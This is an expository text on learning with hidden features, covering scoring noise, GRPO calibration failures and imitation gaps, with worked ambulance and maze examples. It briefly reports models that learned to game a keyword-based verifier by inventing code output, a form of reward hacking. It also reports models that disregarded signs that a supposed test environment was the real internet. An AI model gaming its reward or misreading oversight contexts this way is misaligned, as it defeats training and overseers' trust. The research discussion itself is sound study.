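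One of Anthropic's examples is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask this are probably curious or worried about safety, so Claude can say which chemicals not to mix and why. The answer helps them and gives a malicious sender little they couldn't easily find elsewhere, so it is close to a shared acceptable action. Claude should be more hesitant about a request for detailed instructions for making such gases.

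When no response suits every sender, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the possible harm against the benefit. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to hurt others. It can help with other tasks even if most senders have bad intentions, because the harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. In a simple model, a share p of senders would each cause harm H, the rest would each gain B, and declining is worth 0. Answering is better on average when (1 − p)B > pH. If p is one in a million, declining is better only if the harm is more than about a million times the benefit. A rule against any response that could be unacceptable for some possible sender would block far more, since almost any information has some harmful use.

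The constitution also says that Claude acts reasonably if it does its best with the information available, even if that information later proves false. If an overseer marked an answer wrong because they learned the sender's purpose afterwards, they would be asking for a distinction the model could not have made. But if the sender states a harmful purpose in the message, the model can observe it, and training can teach the model to respond differently.

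### Five kinds of error

Jong and Stone's main test problem, a simulated taxi, shows that a hidden feature can be irrelevant at one point in a task and decisive at another. The taxi moves around a five-by-five grid, collects a passenger at one of four landmarks and drives to another. The destination doesn't affect the best action until the passenger is aboard. After that, it matters everywhere except in four squares, where the layout makes north a best move for every destination. An agent that could not observe the destination could still learn to collect the passenger perfectly.

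The test therefore has to be applied to each observation separately. Adding what the agent could remember, look for or do earlier gives five kinds of error:

| Error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action at an unambiguous observation | The taxi tries to collect a passenger from a landmark that it can see is empty | Feedback |
| Wrong action where the aliased states share a good one | A taxi that cannot see the destination takes a detour to the pick-up point | Feedback, with a learning method that copes with aliasing |
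| Aliased states in conflict | The same taxi has the passenger aboard and drives the wrong way | More information or a new action, such as asking; feedback alone can only improve the average |
| Conflict that memory or a look around resolves | An agent sees an orange or blue signal early on and must later choose the matching action | Feedback, if the agent can store or seek the information |
| Conflict that an earlier action avoids | A robot reaches a dark cellar without a lamp and cannot tell whether there is a gas leak | Feedback on the earlier action |

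The example of the orange and blue signals comes from Carr and colleagues. A correction at the moment of choice doesn't help a memoryless agent, because orange and blue runs require different actions.

The cellar example extends another of their examples, in which switching on a light is useful and safe except during a gas leak. Suppose an inspection robot can neither smell gas nor work in the dark. At the light switch, it must risk either an explosion or a failed inspection, and no correction at that point can remove both risks. But if the robot could have brought a sealed lamp, its mistake was leaving without one, and the overseer can correct that decision even though the robot still cannot detect gas. A shield would do this automatically by blocking any action that might leave the robot without a safe option.

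### Advice in a Minecraft maze

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (Frazier and Riedl, 2019) tested whether an adviser can help an agent through an environment with heavy aliasing. The environment was a 20-by-20 map in the block-building game Minecraft, with high walls and a corridor between hedges where one stretch looks much like another. The agent had to reach a character on the far side by walking forward, turning left or right, or turning round. It lost half a point for each action and earned 1,500 points for entering the corridor, 1,500 for leaving it, and 15,000 for reaching the character.

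Frazier and Riedl used a program with perfect knowledge of the map in place of a human adviser so that they could control the advice. The program gave advice either 5% or 1% of the time, and the advice was either always right or right only half the time. One agent followed advice when it had little confidence in its own policy. Another did the same but kept following each piece of advice for two more steps. A third agent received no advice and had trouble learning within the limit of 1,000 actions per attempt, so the researchers allowed it 1,500.

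Both advised agents learned much faster than the unadvised one, which was still struggling after hundreds of attempts. Even advice that was only 50% accurate was better than none. The unadvised agent spent most of its time near the start and in the first half of the corridor, often following the walls. The agent that reused the advice it received moved through the corridor more evenly and spent more time near the goal during training.

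These results are compatible with the argument about aliased states, because the agents' networks received the 50 most recent frames, a memory that could probably resolve many of the conflicts. Frazier and Riedl describe the adviser as a memory aid that helps until the agent's own policy is good enough.

The scores come from training runs in which advice remained available, so they reflect both what the agents learned and the help they were receiving. Advice might also have helped on a map with distinctive walls, since the goal was distant and rewards were rare. The study gives good evidence that advice speeds up learning in such a maze, but it does not show that advice can teach an agent to distinguish places it reaches after identical histories.

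### Missing, lost and ignored features

The argument treats the agent's observation as fixed, but in a trained system it can be hard to say what the agent observes. The sensors may miss a feature, the learned representation may discard it, or the feature may be represented but have no effect on the action. Feedback cannot restore a feature that the sensors missed, but it can correct the other two failures if training changes the part of the system that causes them.

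*Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes a system that selects informative visual features step by step. At first it lacks the features to distinguish some images that need different actions, but it tries to add them as it learns. However, developers often freeze part of a model, such as the component that encodes images. If the frozen part discards the ambulance, later parts cannot recover it. Feedback that cannot correct an error when developers train only the last stages may therefore correct it when they train the whole system.

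Much of the evidence on ignored features comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that a question was about and checked whether the answer changed. The study tested six models on 83 cases where blurring had little effect on one model's output. A simple classifier reading each model's image encoder could tell blurred images from clear ones with 72–79% accuracy, but the models' top answers changed in only 2–11% of cases.

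Detecting blur is easier than reading the detail that a question asks about, so this does not prove that the encoders held the right answers. Some answers may also have been correct without the blurred detail. For one model, the fifth of cases least sensitive to blurring had an error rate of 10.5% on one benchmark, compared with 0% for the most sensitive fifth. On another benchmark, the least sensitive fifth had the lower error rate, at 15% compared with 25%.

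Zhaoning Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, goes further by repairing the fault. The models had to match a marked point on an object in one photograph to one of four points in another. Three models answered correctly about 36–44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals, recovered the match 14 to 26 percentage points more often from the relevant image regions than from the place where the model forms its answer. In two models, training just 0.02% of the parameters, in components that let one image draw on the other, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points. The training gave the models no new view of the images, so the errors it removed were correctable with what the models already saw.

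Prior expectations can also override what a model sees. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested models on images such as a blue banana. Every model encoded the visual difference, but the strength of the encoding barely predicted whether a particular answer would be right. Models answered wrongly because their expectations, such as that bananas are yellow, outweighed the visual evidence.

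Feedback corrects errors caused by ignoring a feature only if using that feature earns a better result. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found that substantial fractions of predictions stayed the same as images were increasingly blurred, and still received credit on benchmarks. An overseer who rewards such answers does not train the model to use more of the image. Training needs cases where the ignored feature changes the right answer, such as pictures of blue bananas for a model that always calls bananas yellow.

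A successful probe shows that an encoder kept some information about a feature, but it is harder to show that a feature is missing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests 14 frozen image encoders with probes and warns that a poor result does not necessarily mean the information is absent, since the probe may be unable to read it.

Models can also neglect evidence in text and software environments. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reports that some of its models tended to disregard or misinterpret signs that a supposedly simulated test environment was the real internet.

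### When visible clues point to a hidden feature

A feature the agent cannot observe may still correlate with one it can. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that a car unable to recognise emergency vehicles might still register a vehicle's size or colour. Correlations can also mislead a developer who checks features one at a time. If two visible features always appear together, the agent can do without either one as long as it keeps the other. Jong and Stone point out that each copy of a duplicated feature looks irrelevant when tested alone.

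Clues let feedback improve the average result even when the conflict remains. Suppose the traffic ahead moves aside in 80% of cases with an ambulance and 5% of cases without one, and the car can see this. These percentages are invented, like the payoffs. The car's single observation now splits into two:

| Traffic ahead | Share of cases | Chance of an ambulance | Best action | Average payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
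| Moves aside | 12.5% | 64% | Pull over | 0.64 |
| Carries on | 87.5% | 2.3% | Keep driving | 0.75 |

The overall average rises from 0.44 to about 0.74, and the car can learn the new policy from ordinary feedback. But an ambulance is still possible given either observation, so the intersection test gives the same result as before, that no action is always acceptable with a margin of 0.5.

The gain also comes entirely from clear roads, where the average payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.95. When there was an ambulance, the car used to slow down and earn −1. Now it pulls over in 80% of those cases and drives on in 20%, for an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2. An overseer who tracked only the overall average would see a large improvement, even though the car had become slightly worse at dealing with ambulances.

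## Scores: the right average and the noise that remains

The traffic clue helped the car by splitting one observation into two. Within a single observation, scores teach the car through their average.

### The average an agent learns

Suppose the overseer sees the full state and scores every action with its true payoff, r(s, a). The agent can link each score only to its observation, o, and the action it took. Because the agent chooses its action from o alone, the choice doesn't depend on which hidden state it is in. The states behind o therefore occur in their usual proportions whichever action the agent tries, and over many tries the average score for an action approaches

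E[R | o, a] = Σₛ P(s | o) · r(s, a)

where R is the score. In the ambulance example, the averages are the expected values from before: −0.1 for keep driving, 0.44 for slow down and 0.1 for pull over. An agent that picks the action with the highest average learns to slow down and earns 0.44, the most that a car with that view can earn. The overseer may not even know that the car can't see ambulances, but honest scores still lead to the best policy for the agent's view.

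*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) states the result for costs and whole observation histories. It calls the remaining shortfall from the full-state optimum *irreducible regret*, a loss that "cannot be eliminated by learning a more accurate representation". In the car example, this loss is the same 0.56 as before.

The result depends on who was acting when the overseer gave the scores. Suppose the scores come from recordings of a human driver who could see the ambulance. That driver kept going only on clear roads and pulled over only for ambulances, so both actions have an average score of 1, and the recordings contain no scores for slowing down. A car trained on these averages would learn nothing about the risk of driving on.

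The scale of the scores matters too. If they were pass-or-fail with the earlier margin of 0.5, slowing down and keeping going would both pass 90% of the time, so the car would have no reason to prefer slowing down.

In tasks with many steps, the average return after an observation and action plays the same role. But how often each hidden state occurs then depends on the agent's own policy, and one-step value learning can distort the estimates, as it did in the corridor.

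### Why the same action gets different scores

The overseer gives keep driving a 1 on nine occasions and a −10 on the tenth. Every score is correct, but to the car the overseer seems erratic. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, splits the variation into two parts:

Var(R | o, a) = E[Var(R | s, a) | o] + Var(E[R | s, a] | o)

The first part is the average variation within a state, which remains even when the full situation is the same. The second is the variation between states, which comes from the hidden feature. This is *irresolvable reward noise*, meaning variation in scores for the same observation and action that is caused by hidden features and that more training doesn't remove.

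With two states, the second part equals p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the payoffs, where p is the share of cases with an ambulance. For "keep driving", this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 11² = 10.89.

| Action | Average score | Variance due to the hidden feature |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep driving | −0.1 | 10.89 |
| Slow down | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Pull over | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Three other things can make scores or estimates unreliable, and each has a different remedy:

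| Source | In the ambulance example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden feature | An ambulance is sometimes behind the car | Letting the agent observe something new |
| Rater error | The overseer scores the same scene 0.4 one day and 0.8 the next | More careful rating, or several ratings of the same scene |
| Chance in the environment | A pedestrian steps out after the car has chosen | Scoring the decision instead of how it turned out |
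| Too little data | The car has tried slowing down only five times | More scores |

A developer can measure rater error by asking for several scores of the same state and action, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) does. The paper separately estimates the uncertainty from limited data by training several value estimators and measuring how much they disagree. If the developer groups ratings by the agent's observation rather than by state, score differences caused by the hidden feature will look like disagreement among raters.

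Suppose rater error adds a variance of 1 to each score for "keep driving", for a total of 11.89. Averaging five ratings of one scene cuts the variance from rater error to 0.2, but the total only falls to 11.09. Averaging one rating from each of five separate scenes cuts the total to 11.89 / 5, or about 2.4. When hidden features cause most of the noise, rating new scenes reduces it far more than rating the same scenes again.

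Cleaning the data is also risky. If a filter discarded the rare −10 as an outlier, the average score for "keep driving" would be 1, and the car would learn to drive on. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that even real rating errors are hard for existing noise-removal methods to detect when the errors depend on the situation.

Machine-learning researchers often call uncertainty *epistemic* if more data would reduce it and *aleatoric* if not. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) separates the two with the same variance formula, but conditions on which model of the world is correct instead of on a hidden feature. More data can reduce the second term in that paper, but not the second term here.

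Whether uncertainty is labeled aleatoric or epistemic also depends on what the learner can observe. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with two classes that overlap when the learner measures one feature and separate when it measures a second. Likewise, the overseer knows whether the ambulance is there, but its presence is random given what the car can observe.

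According to *JUCAL* (2026), measuring additional useful features reduces aleatoric uncertainty on average but can increase it in particular cases. With the traffic clue, which lets the car see whether the traffic ahead moves aside, the average variance for "keep driving" falls from 10.89 to about 5.9. But when the traffic does move aside, an ambulance is present 64% of the time, and the variance rises to about 28.

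### How many scores the car needs

The average score for slowing down is 0.54 higher than for continuing to drive. With n scores for each action, the standard error of the difference is √((10.89 + 0.23) / n). A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference once it reaches two standard errors, which here requires about 150 scores for each action. The averages for slowing down and pulling over differ by only 0.34, but about 11 scores for each are enough because neither action's scores vary much.

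Almost all of the difficulty comes from "keep driving", because its main penalty, for when an ambulance appears, is rare. After ten tries, there is a 35% chance that no ambulance has appeared. In that case, "keep driving" has a perfect average score of 1 and looks like the best of the three actions.

More scores make the estimated average more precise. With 100 scores, the standard error for keep driving is 0.33, and with 10,000 it is 0.033. But the next score will still be either 1 or −10, and the car can't predict which. A developer who judged training by how well the car predicts individual scores would see the squared error level off at 10.89, the variance of the scores, and might wrongly conclude that the car had stopped learning too early. Other changes, such as a better-informed critic or a less-informed overseer, can reduce the noise in training, but the car still won't know whether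 an ambulance is there.

### Random errors in scores for language models

In most recent experiments on noisy scores, researchers train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The program, or *verifier*, scores correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0, and the researchers deliberately reverse some of the scores. Reversed scores are errors, while scores that depend on a hidden feature are correct, but in both cases the model receives different scores for the same behaviour. The experiments therefore show how well real training methods estimate the average score despite noise.

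Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, measure a verifier by J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. J is also the difference between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers. Their theory predicts that a model improves whenever J is above zero, and that noise affects only how fast it improves. They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first try.

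| Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | J | Solved after training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results agree with the theory about the direction of learning. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, with the noisy ones still behind, so the results don't show that noisy training eventually catches up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

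Variance probably explains part of why the two settings with J = 0.3 have different results despite having the same difference in averages. In the theory, the strength of the learning signal is J divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If 12.8% of answers are correct, that ratio is about 1.6 for the verifier that rejects most correct answers and 0.7 for the one that accepts most incorrect answers. Most answers are wrong early in training, so the second verifier adds noise to most of the scores.

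A hidden feature usually affects every attempt at a task in the same way. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports an experiment close to this situation, in which the researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and with probability p the researchers reversed all the test results for that group. They made a new random draw each time the problem came up again. The reversals multiply the expected learning signal by 1 − 2p, so it shrinks but keeps its direction as long as p is below one half.

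Late in training, the average score on 90 held-out problems was within 1 percentage point of the noise-free result for p up to 20%, about 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower once p reached 40%. The smaller differences are within the uncertainty. At p = 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing 10% of results for individual answers or tests, instead of whole groups, lowered the final score more, from 88.4% to about 86%, though each figure comes from only two runs.

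*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reversed the scores for a random 40% of math questions during training. Qwen-2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when trained without noise. With 50% reversed, the scores carried no information and training collapsed.

Another of their experiments weakens this evidence that noise averages out. When they rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers, it reached 70.2% before declining. Much of the improvement therefore didn't require correct scores. Tolerance for noise also varies between models. In the same work, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of scores were reversed, according to Gupta and Joshi's (2026) review of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*.

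### Errors that change the average

Averaging out noise helps only if the average is right. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from *systematic* ones, which depend on the question or the answer. They trained models on sums with decimals, using a verifier altered to accept any answer containing a chosen word.

When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and invent the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. In both cases the model learned what the average score favoured, so more scores would only have trained it more reliably toward the wrong target.

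An overseer who scores accurately using a feature hidden from the agent doesn't create this problem. The car can't tell whether an ambulance is behind it, so it can't choose to drive on only when that would score well. Systematic rating errors are more dangerous when they depend on something the agent can produce.

### Learning methods that distort the average

Even with correct scores, a training method may not use their average. A popular method for language models, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

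Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested GRPO on outcomes that the model couldn't know in advance. Their synthetic task had 20 categories of yes-or-no question, each with a fixed probability of "yes". The model had to state that probability and was scored against a single answer drawn at random from it. GRPO pushed the model's forecasts to 1%, the lowest value allowed, when the true probability was below one half, and to 99% when it was above. The average gap between forecast and actual frequency was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when the researchers removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores.

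The same thing happened when Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene-editing experiments. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy at predicting the more likely outcome was almost identical, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The ambulance example shows how the division goes wrong. Suppose the car tries each action once in the same hidden state, and GRPO rescales the three scores:

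| Action | Rescaled score, no ambulance | Rescaled score, ambulance | Average, weighted 90% to 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep driving | 1.14 | −1.39 | 0.88 |
| Slow down | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Pull over | −1.30 | 0.91 | −1.08 |

The division shrinks the −10 for a disaster to about the size of the everyday benefit of not stopping. Since clear roads are nine times as common, training now pushes the car to keep driving, which earns −0.1, instead of slowing down, which earns 0.44. Without the division, training favors slowing down again.

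Forecasting real events produces the same failure. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The score was the negative squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores, the share was 7.9%, though some answers then contained gibberish. So correct scores with unavoidable noise can teach good probabilities, but only if the training method preserves the size of rare losses.

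### Repeated data and fixed labels

The usual argument that noise averages out depends on the hidden state being drawn afresh each time, which often isn't the case with recorded data. If a developer replays 20 recorded scenes 100 times each, the car gets 2,000 scores but only 20 independent draws of whether there was an ambulance, because a scene that contains one contains it on every replay.

A language model can usually tell its training questions apart by their wording, so it can memorise each result instead of learning how often such events occur. Turtel and colleagues therefore showed their model each question only once. They report that on a second pass the model in effect "learns the future". *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise warns that forecasts can drift to 0% or 100% after enough passes, and suggests stopping early.

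Even in a single pass, a model that receives a high score for one lucky forecast may learn the reasoning that led to it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that scoring a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises what happened.

Training can still work well under these conditions. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a single pass on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and improved its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, by 30–40%. The model could also search for evidence before answering, which changes what it observes and so can reduce uncertainty that scores alone would leave.

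Label errors that stay fixed are a harder case. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenge earlier claims that models learn well from wrong answer keys. They re-examined supposedly wrong answers used in earlier research and removed 16.4% of the data, mostly because the answers were right. A mathematics model trained only on truly wrong answers scored 8–10% lower than one trained on clean data. These wrong answers came from the model itself, so training on them rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. Training with random answers as labels did even more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7–27.8% lower than before training.

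Their second test used real mistakes that human annotators made when translating questions into database queries, a task where everyday language is often ambiguous. The researchers corrected 372 of 600 training examples, and models trained on the uncorrected set were 5–12% less accurate. Some of these labels may reflect an annotator's reading of an ambiguous question, which works like a hidden feature, but others are plain errors. Either way, the label stays the same on every pass, so repetition reinforces it.

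### Accidental cues

Real observations are rarely identical, and a flexible learner may use irrelevant details to explain variation that comes from a hidden feature. Suppose the car has 20 scores for keep driving, two of which are −10. Its camera records 1,000 irrelevant details, such as red awnings and parked vans, each present independently in 10% of scenes. The chance that a given detail appears in exactly the two bad scenes is 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.15%. On average, 1.5 of the 1,000 details will do so, and the car may learn to pull over when it sees one of them, such as a red awning.

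With 200 scores, 20 of them bad, a perfect match is practically impossible. So new scenes expose accidental cues, but they don't remove the noise behind them. If the whole training set shares a pattern, though, more data of the same kind doesn't help. *Causal confusion* is the general term for learning to rely on such misleading correlations. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent may learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

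Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested what happens when a hidden feature affects the feedback. A simulated robot had to bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In some runs the system couldn't observe the food. The researchers trained the robot either on the true reward or on a reward model learned from comparisons between runs.

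| Source of reward | Can the system observe the food? | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| True reward | No | 99.0% |
| Learned reward model | Yes | 97.3% |
| Learned reward model | No | 4.0% |

The robot didn't need to see the food to do the task, since it succeeded almost every time with the true reward. The reward model, however, had to fit the comparisons using only its inputs. It gave too much weight to one part of the spoon-to-mouth distance, and to a joint angle and two components of the robot's action that were unrelated to the true reward. With this reward model, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food.

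In another experiment on the same task, a reward model that could observe every relevant feature led to success only 60% of the time, so hidden features were not the only cause of failure. Still, the contrast in the table shows that training can fail even when a good policy is available to the agent, because a reward model with the agent's limited view may misattribute what the overseer saw.

Ordinary tests may not reveal this. When Tien and colleagues added several kinds of noise to the comparisons, such as reversing 10% of them, the reward models still predicted held-out comparisons accurately, but robots trained with those models did much worse. One model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. The held-out comparisons came from the same kinds of runs as the training data, so the same accidental cues worked there too. Those cues stopped working once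 the robot sought out situations that the reward model had never seen.

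## Demonstrations: copying someone who knows more

*Imitation learning* trains an agent, called the student, to copy an overseer, called the teacher. In the ambulance example, the teacher can see the road, so they either keep driving or pull over. A student that copies them never learns to slow down, even though honest scores from the same teacher can teach it to.

*Privileged information* is information that a teacher has in training but the student lacks when it acts. Developers often give it to the teacher on purpose. For example, a program that reads the whole map and computes the shortest path can tell a robot the right move at every step, which is far easier than letting the robot find its way by trial and error.

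### The student learns an average of the teacher

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, work out what such a student learns. Training usually minimises the *cross-entropy*, a penalty that is large when the student gave a low probability to the action the teacher took. If π_T(a | s) is the teacher's policy and π(a | o) the student's, the average penalty at observation o is

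−Σₛ P(s | o) Σₐ π_T(a | s) · log π(a | o)

The student's probabilities are the same in every state behind o, so the teacher's policy enters this sum only through its average over those states:

π̄(a | o) = Σₛ P(s | o) · π_T(a | s)

Gibbs' inequality implies that the penalty is smallest when π equals π̄. Weihs and colleagues call this *policy averaging*. The student matches how often the teacher takes each action, but not how those actions depend on the hidden feature.

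The car therefore keeps driving 90% of the time, pulls over 10% of the time and never slows down. This earns 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08.

| Policy | No ambulance | Ambulance | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Teacher | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always slow down | 0.6 | −1 | 0.44 |
| Always pull over | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Copy the teacher | 0.9 | −8.9 | −0.08 |

The copying student pulls over exactly as often as the teacher, but at the wrong times. When there is an ambulance, it still drives on nine times out of ten. More demonstrations only give it a more precise estimate of how often the teacher drives on, which is 90% of the time.

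The *imitation gap* is the difference between a better-informed teacher's policy and the policy a student gets by copying it. Some researchers also use the term for the resulting difference in performance, which is 1.08 here.

Changing how the student uses the demonstrations doesn't help much. If it always takes the most likely action, it drives on every time and earns −0.1. If the action is a number, such as a steering angle, and training minimises the squared error, the student learns the average of the teacher's actions. If the teacher passes an obstacle on the left or the right depending on traffic the student can't see, the student may then steer straight at the obstacle.

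Corrections have the same limit, since the right action is still to drive on in 90% of these identical-looking scenes and to pull over in 10%. They do help with a separate problem, because they cover situations the student gets into but the teacher never would.

### The safe choice and the search that nobody demonstrates

Weihs and colleagues designed a game, Poisoned Doors, in which copying fails completely. The agent picks one of four doors. Door 1 always gives a reward of 1, but opening it requires a ten-digit code whose digits are each 0, 1 or 2. The code is the same in every game. The other doors need no code. In each game, one of them, chosen at random, gives a reward of 2, and the other two each give −2.

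The teacher knows which door has a payoff of 2 and opens it. The teacher seems to the student to choose at random among doors 2, 3 and 4, so the student learns to choose at random among them and earns (2 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −0.67 on average. With N doors, the average is −2(N − 3) / (N − 1), which approaches −2 as N grows. The student would do best to enter the code at door 1 for a certain payoff of 1, but the teacher never opens that door.

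Training on imitation first and then on rewards can make matters worse here, because the student has to unlearn its preference for the other doors and then find the right code by chance among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possibilities.

In another of their examples, the lighthouse, the teacher never demonstrates the search that the student needs. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor, N steps from either end, and the goal is at one of the ends. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there in N steps. The student sees only i steps in each direction but remembers its moves. Its best policy is to walk one way until the end comes into view and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 2N − i steps on average.

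Half of the teacher's instructions are "left" and half are "right". If training covers all positions evenly, the student learns to move at random until it sees an end. A random walk takes (N − i)² steps on average to reach a point where an end is visible, and the goal is then another N steps away on average. With N = 10 and a view of one step (i = 1), the teacher needs 10 steps. The best policy limited to the student's view needs 19 on average, and the student that copies the teacher needs 91.

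The outcome depends on which situations the training covers. If the student learns only from recordings of the teacher, it never sees the teacher turn around. A student that remembers its moves will therefore pick a direction at random and stick to it. Half the time it will reach the wrong end, where no recording shows what to do next.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives a more practical case, in which a fruit-picking robot learns from people. People can tell by touch whether a fruit is ripe. The robot has only a camera, so when it is unsure, it should turn the fruit around and look at the other side before picking it. People have no reason to do that, so the robot never sees it done.

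Weihs and colleagues also tested a two-dimensional lighthouse, varying how far the teacher and the student could see, with 25 training runs for each combination. Students came close to the best policy for their view when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did. They did much worse when the teacher saw only slightly further, although the largest differences in view did not always produce the worst students.

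### How much of the teacher's behaviour cannot be copied

Even a perfectly trained student can't bring the mismatch with its teacher down to zero. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove how much must remain. They measure the mismatch by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the cross-entropy minus the part that comes from the teacher's own randomness. It is zero when the two policies agree. If A is the teacher's action and H the hidden information, the smallest average divergence at observation o is

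I(A; H | o) = Σₛ P(s | o) Σₐ π_T(a | s) · log [π_T(a | s) / π̄(a | o)]

This quantity is the *conditional mutual information* between the teacher's action and the hidden information. It measures how much better someone could predict the teacher's action if they knew the hidden information as well as the observation.

On a clear road the teacher keeps driving, and the student gives this action a probability of 0.9, so the term is log(1/0.9) = 0.105. With an ambulance the teacher pulls over, and the student gives this a probability of 0.1, so the term is log(1/0.1) = 2.303. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In Poisoned Doors the loss is log 3, or 1.10 nats, and in the lighthouse it is log 2, or 0.69 nats, at every step until an end comes into view.

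Once the car's imitation loss settles at 0.325 nats, more demonstrations can't lower it, but new observations can. If the car can see whether the traffic ahead moves aside, the loss falls to about 0.18, and the average payoff from copying rises from −0.08 to 0.42. That is still well below the 0.74 the car could get by learning from scores with the same observations.

The formula measures how strongly the teacher relies on hidden information, but not how much this lowers the student's reward. If driving on in front of an ambulance gave a reward of −1,000 instead of −10, the loss would still be 0.325 nats. If a teacher chose between two equally good routes according to their mood, the loss could be as high as 0.69 nats without lowering the student's reward at all.

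### When copying still works

The loss is zero when the teacher's action depends only on what the student can also observe. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) state this as a condition for perfect imitation. The simulated taxi meets this condition on its way to the passenger, unless the teacher uses the destination to choose between equally good moves.

Copying can also come close to the teacher's performance if the student's history nearly reveals the state. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) defines the *decodability error* as one minus the probability of the most likely state, given everything the student has observed. It proves that if total returns lie between 0 and 1, the averaged policy falls short of the teacher by at most twice the sum of these errors over all steps. For the car, the more likely state has a probability of 0.9, so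 the error is 0.1 and the shortfall is at most 0.2. The actual shortfall is 1.08 on payoffs that span 11 points, or about 0.1 on this scale.

Song and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies, including a dog and a humanoid, that had to walk or run using only the last three camera images. The teacher knew the exact position and speed of every joint. Copying became less competitive with reinforcement learning from images as they added random noise to the motors. According to their theory, this happens because past observations help identify the current state when movements are predictable, but random disturbances keep creating new uncertainty.

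The teacher that performed best at the task was also not always the best one to copy. Teachers trained with extra motor noise sometimes produced better students, and the students predicted these teachers' actions more accurately. This fits the idea that noise makes a teacher's behaviour smoother. If the teacher does nearly the same thing in similar states, a student that confuses those states will still act much as the teacher would.

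The moody teacher suggests a different exception, in which the hidden feature influences the teacher but doesn't affect the result. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, turn this into an exact criterion. They assume someone has drawn a *causal diagram*, with an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects. They call the expert's performance *imitable* if the learner can use the diagram and the recorded behaviour to work out a policy that produces the expert's distribution of outcomes in every world that fits the diagram.

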